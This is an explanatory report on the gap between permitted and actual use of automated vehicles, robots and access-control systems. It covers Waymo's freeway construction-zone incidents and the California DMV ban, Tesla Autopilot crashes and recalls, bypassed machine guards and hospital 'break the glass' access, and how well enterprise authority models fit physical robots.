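Germany's Road Traffic Act most clearly separates approval of the vehicle from approval of where it operates. The federal authority approves a driverless vehicle once, and a state authority then decides whether it may operate on a particular network of streets. A shuttle that works well in one town can be unsuitable for the steep, narrow lanes of the next, and its federal approval does not have to change.

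Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the authorization itself specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself. The Act also creates a permit for automated passenger services. If such a service resembles a taxi, the local taxi licensing authority must consent, which gives British cities a power that Californian cities lack. Passenger permits last at most five years, so they must be reviewed even if nothing has gone wrong.

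China's permissions can be specific to a car model, a speed and a set of roads. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved two level 3 cars for a trial. One, made by Changan, could drive itself at up to 50 kilometres per hour in congested traffic on named roads in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, could drive itself at up to 80 kilometres per hour on named expressways in Beijing. Robotaxi companies have mostly received their permits from individual cities, but national authorities can suspend new authorizations, as they did after the Wuhan stoppage.

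The UN regulation on automated driving systems had not taken effect by early December 2026, because the six-month period for countries to object runs until January 2027. It uses type approval, in which one country's authority approves a product and the other countries applying the regulation accept the result. This suits a braking system, which works the same way everywhere, but an authority in one country is poorly placed to judge the streets of another. National traffic law still determines where and how people may use the vehicle.

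US federal law leaves manufacturers to define the ODD. They certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but those standards do not specify which roads an automated driving system may use or in what weather. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a defect and require a recall, but a company does not need its approval to add freeways to an ODD. The states regulate such changes, and their rules vary.

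### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). In six incidents in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars passed signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones planned in advance, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

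On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo halted its freeway rides the next day.

Waymo decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. Because it owns them all, nobody had to bring a car to a garage. An amended report to NHTSA describes new software that recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave remote helpers more ways to assist a car that had entered one.

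By June 29, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. According to the amended report, the vehicles began returning to freeways on June 25, but Holt (2026) reported the return on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and other press accounts also put it in late July. The earlier date may refer to a limited first stage.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

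The DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit on November 11, and the order became public six days later. It bars driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California, while rides on surface streets continue. In a statement quoted in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can act on an imminent hazard immediately, without the 30 days' notice it must otherwise give.

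To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume. It also halted freeway rides in other states, where the order has no force. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets and continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

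### Why restrict only the freeways?

The DMV could also take the harsher step of suspending a company's permits. A California State Assembly paper notes that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The DMV suspended them in October 2023, which ended Cruise's driverless service in the state.

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a service without closing it. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, limit the area, road types, weather conditions or hours, or require a person in each car. A regulator that can only do nothing or close a service may wait too long, because closing it strands passengers and needs a very strong case. With the freeway restriction, the main drawback for passengers is that some trips take longer.

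A restriction by road type works well only if the danger depends on the type of road. The difference in speed is a good reason to think it does here. A car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and road workers on a freeway often have only a row of cones between them and traffic.

However, city streets also have road works and police officers directing traffic. If the software misreads cones in general, the order keeps the cars out of the most dangerous places for that error but does not fix it. The public statements do not explain why the three cars entered the closure in November, so it is hard to judge how far the problem extends.

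Waymo could not have solved the problem just by excluding construction zones from its ODD, because a car has to recognize a construction zone to stay out of it. Failure to recognize them was one of the software's problems. Blocking planned closures on the map helps only partly, because crews sometimes start late, move their cones or close another lane.

### Who may end a restriction?

A permit sets the most a company may do, so the company can always do less. Waymo restricted its own freeway service in April and again in May, and the recall report doesn't mention an order for either restriction. Waymo also tightened its own weather limits after its cars had problems on flooded roads. It made this change and updated its maps by April 20 as an interim remedy, while it was still developing a permanent one (NHTSA, 2026).

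Voluntary limits can take effect very quickly because the company has the data and can change its fleet's routes without preparing a legal case. In May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides the day after the incidents, whereas the DMV's order took effect six days after the first of the November incidents.

A company that limits its service voluntarily can decide when to lift the limit. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had voluntarily restricted its freeway service in May. In November, the DMV referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), but did not specify who had imposed the restrictions. If Waymo's account is complete, the company decided in the summer that its own repair was good enough. It can still make that decision alone in Phoenix, Miami and Austin unless officials there intervene, but in California the DMV now has to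 agree.

The federal recall did not provide that second judgment. The amended report shows that all the vehicles received the new software, but not that the software worked. The school bus recall had the same weakness, since violations continued after Waymo installed the update.

### How much evidence should reopen the freeway?

The 2026 rules set no minimum amount of evidence for lifting a restriction. The manufacturer submits data describing how it has corrected the problem, and once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. Adding a new type of road to a permit, by contrast, requires at least 25,000 test miles.

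Even that number of miles could reveal little about construction zones. Suppose a test car meets one freeway construction zone every 500 miles, an invented figure. It would meet 50 in 25,000 miles. If the software wrongly enters a fraction p of the zones it meets, and each encounter is independent, the chance of a clean record over n encounters is:

P(no incursions) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, this is about 0.08, so software that drove into one construction zone in 20 would have about an 8 percent chance of passing the test without a mistake.

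A whole fleet needs a far lower error rate. If Waymo's cars encountered 1,000 freeway construction zones a week, again an invented figure, one incursion a year would mean a rate of about 1 in 52,000 encounters. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher, the fleet would need about 156,000 consecutive encounters without an incursion, which would take three years. Several months without an incursion after a repair are therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

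Encounters are also not independent, since seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May and three entered the same closure in November. A thousand successful trips past one well-marked construction zone do not show how the cars would behave at a badly marked one, so the variety of zones matters at least as much as the number of encounters.

Waymo can create variety faster in simulation and on a closed track, where engineers can move cones, dim the lights or remove a sign. The DMV could ask for results from layouts that its own staff or road crews chose, which would make it harder for Waymo to prepare only for closures it already knew about. The agency could also reopen the freeways in stages, for example by day first, or with a specialist in each car. The rules already allow both restrictions.

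## What happens when actual use departs from permitted use?

The practice gap, the difference between what a permit or an operational design domain (ODD) specifies and what a machine and its operators do, can open in three ways:

- **The machine leaves its limits.** The system enters a place or condition it should have avoided, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.
- **A user engages it in the wrong place.** A driver switches on a steering system on a road its maker did not intend it for.
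- **The organization changes settings or routines.** Staff do this without approval, like the technician who sped up the robot arm and left the scanner's distance as it was.

Each kind of departure calls for a different remedy. For example, better detection can keep a machine within its limits, but it won't stop a manager who has decided to ignore those limits.

Some cases are hard to classify. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system, relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. If fog rolls in during a trip and the software doesn't detect it, the machine has left its limits, whereas a driver who switches FSD on in thick fog has engaged it in the wrong conditions. The US regulator NHTSA has investigated FSD crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, it escalated a probe into 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition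 Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026).

### Autopilot on roads with cross traffic

The longest public record of users engaging a system in the wrong place concerns Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance package. It combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic lane steering. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged struck a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver died.

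Tesla advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The highway at Williston, where a Tesla using Autopilot collided with a truck, had ordinary junctions, and Autopilot could not detect traffic crossing its path. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that the truck driver had failed to yield and that the Tesla driver had relied too much on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and ignore Tesla's guidance. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

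Tesla's software already restricted Autopilot according to speed, seat belt use and whether there was a car in front. It could also identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, but it did not use that information to block Autopilot. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions the systems were designed for.

By 2020, the NTSB had investigated four crashes with Autopilot engaged, and it compared them in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

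| Crash | Road | What the car hit | Would a block by road type have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Highway with junctions | A crossing truck | Yes |
| Culver City, 2018 | Freeway | A parked fire truck | No |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Freeway, at an exit with faded markings | A damaged crash barrier | Probably not |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Highway with junctions and driveways | A crossing truck | Yes |

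The Delray Beach crash repeated much of what had happened at Williston. It occurred on a five-mile stretch of highway with 34 intersecting roads and driveways, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The driver, who took this route to work every day, switched on the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before impact. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel. Even a fairly strict attention warning would probably have come too late, but a restriction by road type would have prevented the steering from engaging at all. NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system to its design conditions as one contributing factor.

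### Does the driver decide where the system may run?

Tesla told the board that ODD limits do not apply to a level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that drivers can use Autopilot safely on undivided roads if they stay attentive and ready to take control.

Tesla's manual stated that the automatic steering was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but Tesla treated this as advice that the driver had the authority to override. At level 2 the human is still the driver, and carmakers don't block ordinary cruise control on city streets. Tesla warns owners that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Associated Press, 2024). It has also argued that Autopilot makes driving safer overall.

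The NTSB replied that people are poor at watching a machine that usually works, and that drivers become complacent. It pointed out that SAE's taxonomy treats the ODD of a level 2 system as limited too. The board argued that a company that depends on every driver being attentive and well informed has built a system "designed to fail", because the company can foresee the misuse.

The problem is inattention, which Tesla's statement about attentive drivers does not address, even if it is true. The comparison with ordinary cruise control is also weak, because a driver using cruise control still has to steer and so must watch the road. However, two of the board's four crashes happened on freeways, where blocking use by road type would not have helped. In both Florida crashes, a truck driver had also failed to yield. The four crashes show that use outside the intended roads can be fatal, but not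 how common or how dangerous it was.

Tesla was in the best position to find out how drivers actually used Autopilot, because its cars record large amounts of driving data. When the NTSB asked for any studies of drivers' habits, the company's lawyer answered, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits." Tesla based its views on engineering experience, complaints, social media and reviews of incidents. Nobody had published a measurement of how far actual use departed from permitted use, which the two sides were arguing about.

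The NTSB can only make recommendations, not enforce them, as PBS noted. The five carmakers other than Tesla told the board what they were doing about the restriction. In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company had still not responded to the recommendations after four years, according to TTNews' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. NHTSA, which has the power to act, said it had no plans to develop a way to check that manufacturers limit level 2 systems to their design conditions, but that it would act if it found a defect.

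### The 2023 recall

NHTSA did investigate Autopilot, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency described its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the information was too thin, or Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. Most of the rest fell into three types:

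- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. The drivers had met Tesla's test of attention at the time. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that would run almost anywhere.

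These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out Autopilot drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time. They are still strong evidence that the attention check did not work, because so many inattentive drivers had passed it.

Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, covering about two million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five software changes.

| Problem | Change | Limit of the change |
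|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realize that the steering has switched off | An option that makes the cruise control switch off with it | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers can reverse it |
| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as lights | Does not block Autopilot on these roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they engage it | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
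| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen | The new position is only for Models 3 and Y |

The recall placed more demands on drivers on unsuitable roads. It still let them choose which roads to use the system on, which was closer to Tesla's position in its disagreement with NTSB.

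In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency had found 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the new software. Its test drivers also found that, with the cabin camera covered, the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

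The 20 crashes alone do not prove that the recall failed. In about the year before the recall, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types, or roughly 17 a month. Twenty in four and a half months is a lower rate, but the count was preliminary, and the cars had received the software at different times. A proper comparison would require the miles driven with Autopilot in each period. NHTSA asked Tesla for this mileage, broken down by model, hardware and whether the car had the update.

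Tesla had installed the software in 98.8 percent of the recalled cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). As with Waymo's recalls, installation does not show that the fix worked.

Fatal crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged have continued. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Tesla had crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from federal filings.

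The public versions of these records are redacted. The word "engaged" means only that the system was on, not whether the car was on an unsuitable road, the software made an error within its limits, or the driver could have prevented the crash. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which kind of practice gap was involved, if any.

### When a workplace bends its own rules

A driver who misuses Autopilot usually acts alone. In a factory, a whole shift may know that someone has tied a guard open, and a supervisor may prefer this because the machine produces more with the guard open.

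In 2006, the German accident insurers' association, then called HVBG, published a survey of safety specialists on the bypassing of guards and other protective devices on machines. Respondents estimated that workers bypassed about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time. The association linked about a quarter of machine accidents to the practice. These figures are now 20 years old and are estimates by people who know the workplaces rather than counts from inspections. They may be too high or too low, but the practice was clearly common.

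Suppose a machine jams 40 times in a shift, and each time it takes 30 seconds to open the guard, wait for the machine to stop and restart it. A worker who defeats the guard saves 20 minutes every shift, while the accident it would have prevented may not happen for years.

Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. A strict rule would let staff open only the records of patients assigned to them, but a doctor may urgently need the record of somebody else's patient. Many systems therefore have an exception, often called "break the glass". The doctor enters a reason, the system opens the record at once and logs the access, and an auditor can check the log later.

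In a 2006 paper on access control requirements and audit trails, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied how staff in a Norwegian hospital region used such an exception. In one month, staff used it to open the records of about 54 percent of roughly 99,000 patients. About 43 percent of some 12,000 users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that it was used too often and too widely to count as exceptional. Many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or had little content, and there were far too many entries to audit.

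Most of the access may have been good medical practice that the rule's writers had not foreseen, such as when a patient moved to another ward, so the figures do not show that half the patients suffered a breach of privacy. But a curious employee looking up a neighbor would have left much the same log entry as a doctor covering for a colleague.

The hospital at least had a log, but a worker who tapes down a switch leaves no record. A factory can also provide a controlled exception. EU rules, for example, let a machine move with its guard open only while the worker holds down a control. Workers are more likely to use such an exception if it is quick. If they need it 40 times a shift, the company should fix the jams or redesign the guard.

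### Blocking misuse or watching for it

The most direct response is a technical lockout, which prevents the system from starting outside its permitted conditions. It does not depend on the user's memory or goodwill, and it would have applied on the two Florida highways.

A lockout can enforce only what the machine can measure. Road type is easy to look up, but checking it would not have helped the Mountain View car, which was on a freeway and had trouble with faded lines at a confusing exit. Maps may also be wrong. If the system is on when the car reaches the end of the permitted road, it cannot simply stop steering, so the lockout needs a way to hand control back to the driver. People may defeat a lockout that gets in their way, as they do with machine guards.

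Driver monitoring lets drivers choose where to use the system but checks that they are paying attention. How well it works depends on what the car measures. Autopilot originally relied on small forces on the steering wheel, which a driver can produce by resting a hand on it while looking at a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes measures attention better, unless something covers the lens.

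The other weakness is how long these systems take to warn the driver. NTSB reported that in 2020 Autopilot gave its first visual alert after failing to detect the driver's hands for 60 seconds at 25 miles per hour, or 10 seconds at 90. UN rules for lane-keeping systems require a visual warning after 15 seconds at the latest and a sound after 30. An earlier NHTSA analysis found that most crash situations leave a driver less than three seconds to react, so a warning after 15 seconds may correct a bad habit but will often come too late to prevent a crash.

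Tesla's one-week suspension for habitual inattention works like revoking a grant in office software, because the car can still steer itself but the driver temporarily loses permission to use the function. The suspension doesn't depend on the choice of road, so a driver who stays alert on an unsuitable road keeps the permission.

Designers can also try to predict misuse before they release a product. In its enforcement guidance, NHTSA expects manufacturers to account for misuse they can reasonably foresee. Under the standard ISO 14119, designers of machine guards consider what workers would gain by defeating an interlock, a device that stops the machine when its guard opens. They check whether each task, such as clearing a jam or changing a tool, would be faster or easier without the guard, and if so, they need to change the design.

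Manufacturers can fairly object that almost any misuse looks foreseeable after an accident, but the objection is weaker when the same misuse has happened before. After the Williston crash, Tesla knew that drivers used Autopilot on highways with cross traffic. The Delray Beach crash happened almost three years later.

### What the records leave out

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the person or the machine was in control. If a car has a standard event recorder, US rules require it to store 15 kinds of data. The NTSB judged these too few to establish this for an automated vehicle. The Tesla that crashed at Williston had recorded much more, but only Tesla could retrieve the data, so investigators depended on the company whose product they were examining.

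An event recorder also captures only the moments around an event. Ten crashes on country roads indicate a far higher risk if drivers used the system there for a thousand hours than if they used it for a million, so companies have to report ordinary use as well.

In-service reporting, the collection of data while a product is in use, has gaps even for crashes. NHTSA found that the automatic crash reports Tesla receives are mostly for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. A car may also fail to send a report if it has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna. A crash rate calculated from these reports alone will therefore leave out many crashes. Any comparison with human drivers has to count the same kind of crash for both.

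Developers following UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, use safety performance indicators to detect problems before a crash. Each indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. For the campus shuttle in an earlier section, the claim might be that it almost never runs in rain above 7.6 millimetres per hour, with a threshold of one minute in every 1,000 hours. If the company logs five minutes in 1,000 hours, the claim is false and the company must respond, even if nobody has been hurt.

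An indicator can miss violations if its measurements are wrong. If the shuttle's rain gauge reads too low, the shuttle will keep driving in heavy rain and its log will show no violation. The company should therefore check the gauge against an independent source, such as weather radar. It also has to justify the threshold, because otherwise managers can hide a bad result by raising the limit.

### Can a single score measure the gap?

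A more general measure is the DNA-coefficient, Shariff's score for the difference between written and actual authority. One of Shariff's examples is a robot whose certified safety settings staff have informally adjusted to meet a production target. The score would combine three methods:

- **Decision logs:** an analyst takes a sample of past decisions and compares who should have approved each one with who did. The result is a rate and a direction, such as authority shifting upward or downward from the documented role.
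- **Network analysis:** software uses records of meetings and messages to map who influences whom. If technicians always contact the production manager before changing a robot's speed, that person may be the real decision-maker.
- **Interviews:** staff say whom they would consult about a given decision, which can reveal habits that leave no written trace.

A score of zero means that practice matches the documents exactly. Shariff gives no weights for combining the three results, so two analysts could calculate different scores from the same evidence. Shariff acknowledges that network analysis also raises privacy problems. In some countries, an employer would have to consult the works council before using it.

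Three people must sign a score. Someone from the business confirms that the written rule is current, an engineer confirms that the logs are complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk confirms that the planned use of the score is proportionate to the stakes. For the robot arm, the signers might be the production manager, the controls engineer and the safety officer.

This is the most useful part of the proposal for physical machines, because each person can catch an error that the others would miss. For example, the engineer may know that the log records only planned speed changes, while the production manager may know that the written limit predates a new gripper. But the signatures can quickly become outdated, because a technician can change the speed again an hour after the third person signs.

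The score has a deeper problem, which an invented example can show. Suppose a fleet of automated vehicles runs for 10,000 hours with the system engaged, including 400 hours outside the ODD. The fleet has five serious incidents, three of them in those 400 hours.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9,600 | 400 |
| Serious incidents | 2 | 3 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 0.21 | 7.5 |

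If the score is the share of hours that depart from the specification, it is 400/10,000, or 0.04. Such a low score can mislead, because the incident rate outside the ODD is about 36 times the rate inside (7.5/0.21).

With only five incidents, the ratio of 36 is very uncertain. If the incidents are independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 430. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. If leaving the ODD made no difference, each incident would have a 4 percent chance of falling in the outside hours, and three or more of the five would fall there in only about one in 1,700 such fleets.

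A more useful measure estimates how many additional incidents the departures may have caused:

extra incidents = h × (r₁ − r₀)

Here h is the number of hours outside the ODD, r₁ is the incident rate outside it, and r₀ is the rate inside. For this fleet, the result is 400 × (3/400 − 2/9,600), or about 2.9, so nearly three of the five incidents might not have happened if the vehicles had stayed within their ODD. That estimate is too high if the outside hours were more dangerous for another reason, such as more night driving.

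Shariff advises companies to look first at cases where both the divergence and the stakes are high. The score doesn't measure harm, so somebody must judge the stakes separately. The danger is greatest if software relies on the score automatically. Shariff suggests that an agent could check its authority before acting and proceed only if the divergence is low and all three people have signed. A vehicle with a score of 0.04 might well pass that check and then enter the conditions where most of the fleet's serious incidents happen.

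### When the rule should change

A large gap can also be fairly harmless. Suppose a second fleet, of delivery robots, has an ODD that allows only dry pavement, but its operators also run the robots in drizzle for 2,000 of their 10,000 hours. One of the fleet's five serious incidents happens in that time. The fleet's score is 0.20, five times that of the first fleet, but its serious incident rate is 0.5 per 1,000 hours both in drizzle and on dry pavement.

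In such a case the rule may be too strict. Røstad and Edsberg likewise saw the hospital logs as a way to find needs the access rules should have covered. If doctors on one ward regularly need the records of patients from another, the hospital can add that access to the rule and keep the exception for rare cases, which would leave auditors with a log short enough to read.

The company should not extend the robots' ODD on this evidence alone. With only one incident in 2,000 hours, the true rate in drizzle could still be about ten times the rate in the dry. The company can keep the robots inside when it rains, test their braking and cameras on wet pavement, and then decide. A manufacturer can extend its own ODD, but if the city's permit limits the robots to dry pavement, the city has to agree.

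If the company rewrote the ODD to match what its operators already do, the score would immediately fall from 0.20 to zero, but the robots would be no better at stopping on wet pavement.

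## Which parts of enterprise authority models work for physical machines, and which fail?

An enterprise authority model works much better as a record of who allowed a robot to do something than as a check that software consults before the robot moves. This difference matters for Shariff's claim that such a model transfers to physical machines "without modification", because correcting a record does not change how a machine behaves.

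### The claim at its strongest

Shariff argues that the model does not require the actor to be software. A factory deciding whether a robot may approach a worker faces the same kind of question as a sales department deciding who may approve a discount. In both cases, an actor takes an action on an object, within a limited setting and on the basis of an earlier decision, and actual practice may differ from the documents. The same six elements would therefore also cover a car making an unplanned manoeuvre or a surgical robot changing the path of an incision. Shariff describes the object as "reinterpreted, not redefined".

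A good practical argument for this is that a common record would help accident investigators find out who allowed a machine to act and why, whether it sent an email or moved a pallet. Shariff also notes that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has extended its guidance on AI agents to agents that control devices. The guidance recommends least privilege and human approval for these agents, both of which come from office software.

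Shariff acknowledges offering no new evidence from physical machines, and describes each element in general terms without filling in the record for any of the three examples.

### One robot in one aisle

Suppose that robot 12 carries pallets through aisle 7 of a warehouse, where people also pick goods by hand. An authority relation for entering the aisle might look like this:

| Element | Value | What software can look up | What the record cannot check |
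|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Robot 12, on behalf of the warehouse manager | Whether the robot has a valid key | Whether its brakes still work as they did in testing |
| Action | Enter and drive through at up to 1.2 metres per second | Whether this action is on the permitted list | How the robot will actually move |
| Object | Aisle 7 and whatever is in it | Whether the aisle is on the current map | Who is in the aisle now |
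| Domain-context | Building B, day shift, dry floor | The building and the time | Whether the floor is dry |
| Justification-chain | The March risk assessment and version 4 of the operating procedure | Whether both documents are current | Whether the aisle still looks as it did in March |
| DNA-coefficient | 0.04, with three signatures from October | Whether all three people signed | What staff have changed since October |

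Software can look up part of every element, but the rest depends on the state of the warehouse. Office records have this problem too, but less severely, because the record is often the thing being acted on. A discount request exists in the sales software, and the director approves it by changing its status there. An aisle exists separately from the map, which may be wrong after staff move a shelf and aisle 7 keeps its number but gets narrower.

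Shariff partly anticipates this by requiring the object to mean the same thing in every domain, including the real world. However, the proposed check only compares records with other records to confirm that each linked record exists and is not out of date. Somebody still has to check that the records match the physical conditions in the aisle.

The six elements also include no expiry, speed limit or fallback. A company could write these into the domain-context, or into the procedure that the justification-chain cites, without changing the format. But a robot's software could not then rely on the fallback being in a particular place. That is a serious omission for a machine that is already moving, so "without modification" is too strong once software uses the record to control movement.

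### What carries over

Much of an enterprise authority model concerns people and documents, and this part works about as well for a robot as for an office agent.

| Feature | Use in the warehouse | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One manager answers for robot 12's work in aisle 7 | The manager has the time and power to stop it |
| Identity | A digital key shows that a request comes from robot 12 | Nobody has swapped its scanner for a different model |
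| Expiry | Permission for the aisle ends at 6 p.m. | The robot can get out by then |
| Versioned changes | A new speed limit cancels approvals under the old one | Staff record mechanical changes as well as software changes |
| Attenuation | The fleet software cannot assign an aisle that another company controls | The robot still has something safe to do |
| Promotion gates | The robot works at night before it works among people | The tests resemble the day shift |
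| Audit trail | A log shows who allowed each entry | The log also records what the robot did |

Promotion gates fit physical machines particularly well. The World Economic Forum advises companies to start with work where mistakes are minor and staff can reverse them. Robot 12 could begin by moving empty pallets at night. The Forum also wants a named person to approve every material change in what an agent can do or where it works. That rule would have applied to the technician in an earlier example who raised a robot arm's speed without telling anyone.

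Attenuation needs a small addition. In office software, a delegate can end up with no permissions at all, and usually nothing bad happens. A moving robot always does something, even if it only brakes. Suppose that one rule orders robot 12 out of aisle 7 and another closes the only exit. Each rule merely narrows the robot's authority, as attenuation allows, but together they forbid it both to stay and to leave. The permissions therefore have to meet a further condition:

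Permitted(t) ∩ Safe(x) ≠ ∅

Here Permitted(t) is the set of actions the robot may take at time t, and Safe(x) is the set of actions safe in its current state x. The condition requires at least one action to be in both sets. In practice, the designer reserves a fallback action that no later rule can remove.

### Signed permissions inside a robot

Access control already exists inside some robots. ROS 2, an open-source framework that many robot builders use, divides a robot's software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages over named channels called topics. For example, one node might publish camera images and another might subscribe to them. In access control terms, the node is the subject, the topic is the object, and publishing and subscribing are the operations.

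A ROS 2 permission file is a real grant, with a named holder, start and end dates, and a list of topics the holder may use. A default rule can deny everything else, and a signature on the file reveals any later change. The example in *Setting access controls* lets a demonstration node publish on a topic called "chatter". With strict enforcement on, the node fails to start if someone redirects it to another topic. The example grant does have an end date, but it lasts ten years.

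The file controls which kinds of messages a node can publish, but not the values in them. A navigation node with permission to publish wheel speeds can therefore request either 0.3 or 3 metres per second. The file can still stop the camera software from driving the wheels, which is useful if an attacker takes over the camera.

The protection also depends on how the builder sets it up. ROS 2 leaves security off by default. Even with security on, a node with faulty security files still starts without protection unless the builder has also chosen strict enforcement. The *SROS2* (2022) security tools can derive permissions from a running system. This saves work, but it copies whatever the nodes do into the specification, so the practice gap starts at zero even if a node is doing something it shouldn't.

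Revocation has been another weak point. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a design flaw, reported by researchers in 2022, that let a compromised node keep its access after its certificate was revoked. According to Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security*, the Humble release added support for certificate revocation lists, but these help only if the robots receive and check them.

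### When refusing is not safe

Access control treats refusal as the safe answer. In Wei and Xiong's model, for example, the enforcement point refuses any call whose possible effects are unknown. This makes sense for a payment, because refusing it leaves the money where it is.

Refusing to act can be dangerous for a moving machine. If a car on a freeway loses its data connection and cannot confirm that it may continue, a refusal could leave it in a live lane, like the robotaxis in Wuhan. A drone that refuses every command in flight would crash.

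*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by Barak Or (2026), therefore gives a runtime check five possible results: authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or pass the decision to a person. The record of each decision also includes the fallback. Barak Or runs a company in this field and has not tested the scheme. The simulated excavator supports the reasoning, though, because it had to make a further movement before it could stop.

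### Looking up a fact and estimating a distance

A hospital's software can look up which department a nurse works in. The entry may be wrong, but it stays the same until somebody changes it. A robot's distance from the nearest person changes constantly, and the robot can only estimate it.

In Or's example, a warehouse robot drives at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. The stopping formula from an earlier section requires 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres of clear floor. If something blocks the robot's view so that it can rely on only 0.8 metres, the check should not authorize the movement, however high the planning model's confidence is.

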